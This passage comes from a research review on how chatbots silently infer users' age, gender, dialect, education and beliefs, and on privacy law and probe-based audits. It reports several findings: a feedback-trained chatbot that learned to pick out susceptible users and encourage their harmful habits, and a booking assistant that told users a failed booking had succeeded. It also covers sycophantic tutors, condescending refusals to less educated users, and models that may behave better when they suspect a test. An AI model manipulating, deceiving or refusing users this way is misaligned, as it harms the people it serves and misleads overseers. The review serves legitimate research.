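The design doesn't support the conclusion that the model encodes the user's age but cannot report it. A three-billion-parameter model may be bad at matching codes to groups, and the experiment had no comparison task, such as giving the code for something the user had stated, to rule this out. The probes offered as evidence that the model encodes age were trained on the same 600 conversations, and they read the activations after an added sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is". The experiment does show that a model can fail to report a user's age for reasons unrelated to the politeness or caution that may explain GPT-5's refusals, so a wrong answer to a direct question is as ambiguous as a refusal.

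### An implanted fact and an inferred one

Each gender model is trained to assume the same gender for every user. The female version gives a man who asks about iron the advice for women, though nothing in his message prompted the guess. An ordinary chatbot uses one network to make different guesses about different users, based on a few words from each. A method can therefore succeed at detecting the implanted fact by picking up how training changed the network, without being able to tell users apart.

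The implanted fact is probably also much stronger than a passing inference. The model learned it from hundreds of consistent examples, whereas a user's mention of a dress or a hook turn is slight evidence, which the next message may reverse. Balasubramanian and Feizi could also subtract the original Gemma, although they say that results were similar without it. A chatbot that learned to model its users during its main training has no earlier copy that differs only in that respect.

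The success of prefilling may carry over least to ordinary chatbots. The secret-keeping model already had its answer when the auditor wrote "The gender I've concluded for you is:", but an ordinary chatbot given the same words might be guessing for the first time, as with Chen and colleagues' reading probes. The auditor in these tests also had only two answers to choose from, so the success rates don't measure how often a method would report a gender when the model had inferred none.

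A better test would train a model to follow a rule for guessing something about the user, rather than training in the guess itself. One model in Cooney and colleagues' collection comes close. It gives uncritical praise to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers and balanced feedback to everyone else, and it denies doing so. Its feedback depends on cues in what each user writes, and the experimenters know which users should trigger the praise. Cooney and colleagues used the model to test whether detectors could catch its denials. It could also be used to test whether a readout can identify, in each conversation, whether the model has taken the user for an Anthropic researcher.

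## How silent inferences change the answers people get

Researchers can test whether a cue about a user matters by changing only that cue and comparing the answers, as Jin and colleagues did, without reading the model's guess. The false claim about flights to Hawaii followed a guess that experimenters had imposed on the model, and GPT-5's career advice followed a sport in its memory. Other experiments have varied dialects, names, biographies and the quality of users' English. Most measure only the effect on the answers, not whether the model formed a guess about the user.

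### Dialect and names

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models short texts, such as tweets, that never mentioned race and were written in either African American English or standard American English. For example, one text began "I be so happy when I wake up" in the first dialect and "I am so happy when I wake up" in the second. The researchers asked the models what the writer was like and compared the probabilities they gave to various adjectives.

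The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the versions in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". American psychologists have surveyed racial stereotypes with similar lists of adjectives since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any those surveys had recorded. In hypothetical decisions, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often for murder. These models are now outdated, but the method remains the clearest example of varying only a cue.

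The models use flattering adjectives for Black people when asked about them, so they would have described the writer favourably if they had inferred that the writer was Black and applied those stated views. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hid the newer models' prejudice without removing it. The experiment uses the models' word probabilities to measure how they judge the writer's character, but it doesn't measure whether they inferred the writer's race. The writer is also a third party, not the model's user.

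In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had the company's models answer 1.1 million opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, varying the user's first name. At the time, ChatGPT could see the user's name in about 15% of chats. In one example from a public collection, the user asks for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The name affected how often ChatGPT chose each meaning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

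A chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers proves little. The researchers had GPT-4o read pairs of answers without knowing which name each was for. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The measure is

*H* = *F* − *R*,

where *F* is the share of pairs in which the answers did go to the stereotypical recipients and *R* is the share in which they went the other way. If names have no effect, *F* and *R* are equal and *H* is zero, even if many pairs look stereotyped by chance.

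For gender, *H* was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. It was highest on open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. For the other models, it stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86). They agreed less about race, where the correlation was as low as 0.34 for Hispanic names, so the race results are less reliable.

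Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, and found stereotyping roughly 3 to 12 times as common as after it. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on human feedback left dialect prejudice in place. The two studies used different cues, and training may suppress a model's response to a name more easily than its response to a way of writing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect bias that depends on how people write or what they write about. Their low figures are reassuring about first names in ChatGPT, but they don't show that other cues have equally small effects.

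Cues spread over a whole conversation can have larger effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* compared film recommendations from five models. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child made a significant difference on all five, while cues suggesting a White user made none on any of them. This may be because the models already treat a user who gives no cues much as they treat a White user. Telling the models to ignore demographics had little effect, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the stereotype. Yan, Wu and Le measured activations as well as answers, but they did not separate the model's guess about the user from the topic of the cues.

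### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A wrong answer does much more harm than a stereotyped film list. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' scores with their scores on the questions alone. In one experiment, each pair of biographies differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 school science questions.

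| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama scored lower with every biography, and lower for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have hurt its performance.

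Some of the questions Claude lost points on were ones it refused to answer, which count as not correct. Across all the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It would not tell one of these users which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users and under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

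Some of these replies suggest that Claude was speaking as the person in the biography. Asked how to beat inflation, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." If it did this often, some of its wrong answers may imitate what such a person would say rather than reflect a judgement about what such a person should hear. The biographies also state the user's background or make it obvious, so the experiment measures the effect of information the user has given, not of a silent inference. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares bias from dialect with bias from stated profiles, discusses the study under the heading "Explicit Identity Penalty".

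A user's fluency in English is a subtler cue than a biography. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that people who write less fluent English are at a disadvantage. They took requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each into English at various levels of fluency. They scored the translations from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, spelling and development of ideas. Then 34 open models answered 5,000 of the translations, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale.

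Each extra point on one of these qualities raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21. The models matched users' weaker organization and plainer vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polished email because their English is weak may therefore get a less polished one.

The models may have given worse answers to flawed requests without guessing anything about who wrote them. Spelling and punctuation, along with the development of ideas, had the strongest effects, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these affect how clearly the request comes across. A human editor with no opinion of the writer would also do worse with a vague request. The grader saw a good translation of the original, which made the grading fairer, but the models saw only the flawed version. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter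 could keep the flawed request and add a line showing that the writer is a fluent speaker typing in a hurry. If the answer improved, the model's guess about the writer would be part of the cause.

### Agreeing with what the user believes

Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found it in all five chatbots it tested, on four kinds of task. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later examined when it arises by testing 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did.

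When the user's objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had been confident in as often as answers they had been unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence should change its answer more often when it is unsure, so these models seem to have responded to the disagreement itself. But Yao and colleagues measure behaviour, and the model has nothing to infer because the user states the disagreement. A model makes a silent inference when the user only hints at a view, as in the question about experts who "lie about climate change".

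Sycophancy also appears to have more than one form inside a model. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah studied three hypothesised modes of it in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while linear classifiers on the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. This is more direct evidence than most, but it concerns how the model is being sycophantic, not what the model infers about the user's opinion. An experimenter could test for that inference by training a probe on users who state their opinions, applying it to users who only hint at theirs, and checking whether steering along the probe's direction changes which side the model takes.

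*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, shows how a chatbot can use an accurate description of a user's mistake. Twenty-four students new to machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. A separate model, which had the solutions, read the student's messages and described what the student wrongly believed. Both chatbots received this description, but only one was instructed to be sycophantic. The other tended to correct the mistakes without further instructions.

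Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best achievable one with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic chatbot, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because these questions revealed little of what the students believed. The researchers therefore encouraged participants to form their own hypotheses first.

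The study is small, and its sycophantic chatbot followed an instruction that a commercial developer would be unlikely to give. The guess about the user was also written out in text, so nobody had to read it from activations. Still, the experiment provides evidence on how people perceive sycophancy, which other research mostly lacks. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they had not evaluated people's perceptions of it. Bo and colleagues' students mostly did not notice it, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot was helping them.

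### Learning which users to exploit

User satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, and developers can train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when they do. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by another model. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the cycle.

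In one setting, people tell a chatbot therapist about a destructive habit. Only "gameable" users give high ratings to replies that encourage the habit. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In one conversation, a pharmacist who gambled said she planned to take medication from work and sell it, and a trained chatbot called the plan clever.

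The harm was hard to detect with standard tests. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings and backfired in others. Without the filter, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

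In the main experiment, a memory section described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, so the chatbot only had to read this, not infer it. The follow-up experiments are better evidence of inference. They removed the memory section and had both kinds of user open with the same message, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

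A little arithmetic shows why training would reward this. Suppose the chatbot gives probability *p* to the user being gameable. A harmful reply raises its reward by *g* if the user is gameable and lowers it by *l* if not. The harmful reply pays on average when

*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the chatbot benefits on average from giving the harmful reply only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With 2% gameable users and no cues, *p* is 0.02, and harming everyone would bring a net gain only if *g* were more than 49 times *l*. A chatbot that can identify the 2% gets the gain without the losses. In the follow-up experiments half the users were gameable, so the chatbot lost less from mistakes, which may help explain the 20%. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates to depend on how common gameable users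 are.

Williams and colleagues observed the chatbot's behaviour and its written reasoning, but did not read its activations. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it included a plan to manipulate them. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

All the users were simulated, and some settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. But training on real users' thumbs-up has gone wrong at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was excessively sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The incident is evidence that such feedback can teach a deployed chatbot to flatter people in general, but the evidence that chatbots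 learn to pick out susceptible users so far comes only from simulations.

### Whether deception needs a picture of the listener

A language model may be able to tell a single lie without knowing anything about the user. To keep someone deceived over many conversations, it would have to track what they believe, what they are likely to check, and which explanation they would accept if something looked wrong. It would therefore need an accurate, regularly updated user model, and someone who could read that user model might find signs of the deception there.

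The arithmetic above supports part of this, since targeting a small minority is worthwhile only if the chatbot can identify them. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a model in training usually has no information about the individual paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average.

Such tricks are also the argument's main weakness. The booking assistant's lie worked because no user could see that the booking had failed. The assistant only had to represent that fact, which was the same for everybody, and nothing about the particular person. A deception that relies on something users generally can't check could last a long time without a detailed user model.

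A model can also identify exploitable users by a trait that seems unrelated to vulnerability. In another follow-up experiment, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups, so that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not. The chatbot learned to exploit the first group faster than it had users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. An auditor who searched this model's activations for gullibility might find nothing, because the model could identify its targets from their preference for red alone.

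A detailed user model is not a sign of deception, because a good teacher and a con artist both need to know what someone believes and where that person will go wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, both chatbots had the same note about the student's misconceptions, but one used it to correct the misconceptions and the other used it to agree with them. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding their chatbot over longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Their results are evidence about manipulation within one or two replies, and provide little evidence about deception that lasts longer.

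### When tailoring helps

Many silent inferences are useful. A beginner who asks about supply and demand probably wants a beginner's explanation, and a traveller in Paris probably wants prices in euros. Yan, Wu and Le warn that removing the age signal from a model's activations could also remove recommendations that suit or protect a child, so they don't propose their method as a ready-made fairness fix. A chatbot that ignored every cue would still rely on default assumptions, which would suit some people better than others.

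Eloundou and colleagues describe the disagreement over how a chatbot should treat users' names. It could ignore what a name suggests about the user, because names are an unreliable guide to gender or race, or it could use the suggestion where doing so makes the answer more useful on average. Under the second policy, people for whom the guess is wrong get a worse answer without being told why, and the average doesn't show this.

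Choi and colleagues propose judging each adaptation by whether the user would endorse it if fully informed about it, rather than ruling for or against personalization in general. The currency conversion passes easily. The claim that there are no direct flights to Hawaii fails, since nobody would agree to be told something false because they sounded poor. Declining to answer a science question because the user grew up in a village also fails.

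The test's condition that the user be informed matters most for sycophancy. The students in Bo and colleagues' study were content with the chatbot that agreed with them, and the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations rewarded the chatbot that harmed them. Neither group knew what the chatbot was doing. The students would probably have objected if they had learned that it had a note of their mistake and praised the mistake anyway. But some people might knowingly choose flattery, and flattering them would then pass the test.

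Children are a difficult case, because a fully informed twelve-year-old might still reject the age-appropriate film list that a parent would endorse. The test also applies to only one user at a time. A girl and a boy might each endorse being given a story whose hero shares their gender. Eloundou and colleagues worry that small differences of this kind, repeated across hundreds of millions of users, could reinforce stereotypes even if no single user would notice or mind.

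In practice, the test also requires someone to know what the model guessed, and a user who sees only the finished answer doesn't. When the guess is harmless to mention, the chatbot can state it. A short note such as "I've assumed you want this in euros" lets the Canadian back from a week in Paris correct the guess. Stating a guess about someone's income or health is more delicate, because many users would object to the guess itself, even if the chatbot used it well.

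## Privacy: what people accept and what the law says about inferences

Users can't correct a guess they don't know about, but some may dislike being told. Two small studies have tested how people react to seeing what a chatbot could have inferred about them.

### Seeing the guesses during a conversation

The first study tested TalkTuner, the chatbot to which Chen, Wu and colleagues had added a live display of their probes' readings. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes how 19 people used a chatbot to choose an outfit for a friend's birthday party, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. They did one task without the display and one with it. In the other task, they could also override a reading and have the chatbot answer again.

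After six turns of conversation, the display agreed with what participants said about themselves 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status, the fourth attribute on the display. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that it was so accurate. However, always showing "adult", "college" and "female" would probably have done better, with an average of about 86%. It would have been right about gender for 11 of the 19 participants and about age and education for practically everyone, because all had at least a college degree and probably all were between 18 and 64, a single age group on the display. The 78% is therefore weak evidence that the probes can tell real users apart.

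Over whole conversations, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Chen and colleagues saw several wrong readings that matched how the chatbot was treating the user. For example, the display classified one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its inferences about them. Experimenting with the controls often lowered that trust. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and three other participants got more detailed ones. Another participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A loss of trust may be the right response to such behaviour, so it doesn't count against the display.

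Participants strongly wanted to see the readings (6.1 on average on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0). Five nevertheless said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy, including some who were concerned about targeted advertising. One said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

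The sample was far from representative, since 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers and nine had doctorates. The study therefore shows little about people with low incomes or little schooling, who have the most reason to object to guesses about their income or education. One participant pointed out that a poor user might feel uncomfortable correcting the display by setting their own status to "low".

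### Which inferences people accept

In the second study, from May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States inferences about themselves. A language model, prompted to make inferences, drew them from each person's exported chat history, not from activations. The researchers say they can't tell whether a commercial chatbot would form the same inferences in ordinary use.

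Each of the 18 participants rated about 12 inferences. They picked half of these themselves, and the system picked the other half because they were likely to be sensitive. Participants considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Because of how the inferences were picked, the averages don't describe a typical set.

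Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences of this kind and 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. Silent inferences are likely to surprise people who learn about them, so telling users early what a chatbot infers might make them more comfortable. However, the study compared different inferences and did not test whether a warning helps.

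Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Participants also objected to some accurate inferences. They considered 23 of the 166 accurate ones of little use to the system, often because the inferences concerned their private lives and they used ChatGPT mainly for work.

Participants' comfort depended most on who would use an inference and for what purpose. The table gives their average comfort, out of 5, for all inferences and for the categories they were most and least willing to share.

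| Use of the inference | All | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider improves conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the figures can't separate their effects. One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot that changes how it talks to her, and a silent inference can cause that kind of change.

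Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, limit who could use true ones, let temporary ones expire, and approve any sharing with third parties. They relied on seeing which messages had led to each inference to make these decisions. A provider could supply this evidence for inferences that a model writes out. Supplying it would be much harder for inferences that appear only in the activations, because even the researchers' best tools often can't show what produced a reading.

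The participants' comfort with providers may not extend to the wider public, because 15 of the 18 used chatbots daily and all were willing to let researchers' software process their chat histories. Some of the comfort was also closer to resignation. One participant said he had "signed away that violation" in return for help with emails.

### What an agent's choices give away

An outsider can also learn about a user without the provider sharing anything. AI agents increasingly deal with other people and companies on a user's behalf, and their choices reflect the information they hold about that user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much a company or collaborator could learn from an agent's replies to ordinary requests, without access to its records. In the paper, "user model" means the information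 that an agent draws from its memory of past conversations, not guesses held in its activations.

The UMPeek method recovered users' preferences, constraints and routines. For example, when one system suggested places to visit in Iceland, its emphasis on camera-friendly locations revealed the user's interest in travel photography. Across four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, UMPeek reached an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method. In a smaller test, using a series of replies instead of single ones raised the score from 0.003 to 0.65.

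Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. Within three requests, UMPeek reached an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the next-best method. The researchers used invented users and tested only 20 facts per service, after confirming that the service had retained each one. The scores therefore measure how much of the retained information leaks, not how much of everything a user has said.

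Screening each reply for private information helped only moderately. With two such defences, UMPeek still recovered about 65% and 90% as much after 16 follow-up requests as it did without protection. A stricter defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalization, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the F1 score to 0.19, but no setting both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as before. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal something about the user are often the ones that make personalization useful.

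The same problem should arise for any guess that changes an agent's choices, even one that exists only in activations, although the experiments did not involve such guesses. Deleting stored records would not prevent the problem if the agent made the same guess again from the current conversation.

### How the law treats inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their health, economic situation or interests. Tailoring an answer to a guess about the user's income seems to fit this definition, even if nobody designed the system to do it.

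Article 9 gives special protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and to data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only under specific exceptions. The four attributes TalkTuner displays (gender, age, education and income) are not on the list.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered sensitive facts that are not stated in published data but can be inferred from it. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data is processing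 of special-category data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

The court rejected a narrower reading of Article 9 based on its wording. The article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The court reasoned that this distinction would weaken the protection the law is meant to provide.

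This reasoning could apply very broadly to chatbots. A request for a dinner with pasteurised cheese and no wine would contain health data if a reader could deduce a pregnancy from it, even if the model made no such guess. But the case concerned records that anyone on the internet could read, and a court might reach a different conclusion about a guess that no person ever reads.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them, and its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone. The state's attorney general and his deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that this right covers inferences a business generates internally, because it extends to information collected "about" a person, not only from them.

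An inference has to meet two conditions. It must come from the kinds of information that the law lists, which include online activity, and the business must use it to create a profile, meaning to predict a significant characteristic of the person. A company may protect the algorithm behind an inference as a trade secret, but must normally disclose the inference. Bonta and Lee add that wrong inferences about sensitive matters, such as pregnancy, can be especially painful. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) that their opinion carries weight with courts but does not bind them.

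A more recent amendment, AB 1008, concerns the form personal information can take. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information," a key phrase quoted by Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* An earlier version instead named the model weights of neural networks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Weights, unlike activations, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

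People disagreed about whether the amendment changed anything. Mahoney (2024), writing for California's privacy agency, said it underscored existing law. An industry coalition that included CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto it, partly because the bill did not define an AI system. The final wording could matter for silent inferences because a chatbot that guesses a user's gender but always declines to state it may still be "capable" of stating it, since a different prompt or a probe could produce the answer.

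### Whether a user can demand a guess that lasts for seconds

Suppose a model infers that a user is a French woman while answering a question about exchange rates, and the activations disappear once the answer is complete. Neither the Court of Justice nor the California opinion addressed a case like this, and the law supports arguments both for and against the user's right to see the guess.

The argument for "yes" starts from how broad the definitions are. The guess relates to an identifiable person if she is logged in, and it affects how the chatbot treats her. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, included inferred data in its draft guidelines on what people can request access to, according to Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation*. The Board adopted the final version in March 2023, according to Mondaq's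 *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*.

The fact that a person can't read activations directly doesn't seem to settle whether they are personal data. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) makes a similar argument about what models learn in training, comparing it to encrypted text, which remains personal data for whoever has the key. A probe could serve as the key to activations, but it is much less reliable, because decryption recovers the original exactly, while a probe gives an estimate and may be detecting only the wording.

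The argument against requiring a business to disclose the exchange-rate guess is that nothing is left to hand over. The guess existed for a few seconds, and a business in California has 45 to 90 days to answer a request. Bonta and Lee give the example of a business that works out a nine-digit postal code to complete a delivery. If it then deletes the code and doesn't use it to predict anything about the customer, it has no inference to disclose. The exchange-rate guess is also temporary and helps with one task, but it predicts a characteristic of the user, so it meets only part of the test for exemption.

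The Hamburg data protection authority's view also seems to favour "no", but its argument is about weights. In a 2024 discussion paper, it argued that language models don't store personal data, so people can demand access to a system's input and output but not to the model itself. It also said that any processing of personal data in a system built on a language model must comply with the GDPR, and activations are part of that processing.

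A provider that keeps the conversation could also recreate the model's guess about the user. The same version of the model, given the same text, would compute nearly the same activations, and a probe could read them. But the right of access generally covers data that a company already has, and it probably doesn't require the company to run an experiment to produce more.

Asking the model what it inferred would be easier but less informative. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), which considers personal data stored in weights, suggests answering access requests by prompting the model. For a silent inference, the prompt would produce a new guess, which might differ from the one that affected the original answer.

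The law therefore seems unlikely to give people a right to see a guess that nobody has recorded. Its other requirements would still apply to the guess. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data and must treat people fairly while it does so, however briefly the data exists. According to the abstract of *Tell me something new*, exercising data rights reveals little if those rights don't cover inferences, but if they do, their limits are hard to draw and they may conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy.

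### Guesses that a company declares or stores

The position is clearer when a company makes a guess openly. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from how they used it, and it began introducing the system in January 2026. The estimate has a stated purpose, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor can challenge the result by verifying their age, though this may require a selfie, which is more personal data than the estimate used.

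Even when a service declares its estimate of a user's age, the language model that writes the answers could silently form its own impression from the user's spelling or interests. An adult who had verified their age might still get explanations written for a teenager, and the verification procedure would not reveal why.

ChatGPT's memory feature is a clearer contrast because it stores its inferences as readable text. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT data through the GDPR's right of access. For 96% of the entries, a keyword search found no request to remember anything. The search may have missed some indirect requests, but the system evidently created most entries without being asked.

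About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Seven per cent contained special-category data, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. Both figures come from GPT-4o's classification of the entries. In a check of its judgements about personal data, it agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time, so the 7% is approximate.

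Users can read, change and delete their memory entries, and a researcher or regulator can examine them through an ordinary access request. None of this is possible for a guess in the model's activations. However, memory entries are easier to leak, sell or subpoena than activations.

### The readout as a profile

Reading out a silent inference makes it more like a memory entry. A probe takes a guess about a user's religion or income, which was spread across thousands of numbers that nobody looks at, and turns it into a labelled statement that a company can store, search and combine with other data. A provider that checked every conversation for signs of religious discrimination would have to estimate every user's religion, and might create special-category data that it did not previously hold.

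The readings would also contain errors. European and Californian law give people a right to have inaccurate personal information corrected, but correcting a reading could erase evidence of the model's mistake. If a display shows "Russian" for a Canadian user, the entry is wrong about her but may accurately record what the model guessed, and changing it to "Canadian" would destroy that record. A provider could instead label the entry as the model's guess and put her correction beside it, but it would then hold two pieces of information about her instead of one.

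The same conflict affects tools that users might run for their own protection. Dash and colleagues trained models to anticipate what ChatGPT would remember from a message and to suggest a less revealing wording. Over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the inference. But to warn someone that a message suggests an illness, the tool must first infer the illness. Running it on the user's computer would keep that inference private, but a tool that uses a probe needs the chatbot's activations, and a commercial chatbot's activations are on the provider's computers.

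Providers could limit the risk by showing readings only to the user concerned and deleting them when the conversation ends. They could also keep only totals for large groups, since California's definition of personal information excludes aggregate data, but they couldn't use those totals to explain what happened to one person. A provider that deletes each reading immediately has less to leak, but it can't use the reading later to explain why the chatbot told a user there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

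## Using readouts for oversight and audits

Suppose a chatbot under development sometimes tells people, wrongly, that there are no direct flights to Hawaii. Readouts could help in four ways. Before release, engineers could read the model's activations during the wrong replies to look for a cause. An auditor could test whether people the model infers are poor get worse answers than others, on any topic. After release, software could monitor each conversation and remove the model's inference about the user's income before it affected the reply. The chatbot could also show users that inference on a dashboard like TalkTuner's and let them change it.

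The amount of error that is acceptable depends on the use. Engineers looking for a cause may lose some time investigating a wrong reading before they drop it. An auditor comparing groups can tolerate many random errors, but not errors that fall mostly on one group. Software that intervenes in live conversations acts on every reading without human review, so a wrong reading can change the answer a user gets. Users can spot some mistakes on a dashboard, but not their source. A woman who sees "male" can't tell whether the model inferred the wrong gender or the dashboard shows the model's inference incorrectly.

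The evidence is uneven too. The replies in Russian show how a readout can help engineers trace odd behaviour to faulty training data, and Chen and colleagues tested a dashboard with 19 people. Removing a model's guesses about the user during a conversation has worked in some experiments and made things worse in others. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards "no information", they got more stereotyped answers.

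### Whether Claude takes a conversation for a test

The best-documented practical use is Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Among other things, Anthropic checked whether Claude had guessed if it was talking to a person who needed help or a researcher testing it. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and the test then reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. Claude sometimes mentions such a suspicion in its visible reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, which describes one activation at a time in ordinary text, to look for suspicions that Claude doesn't mention.

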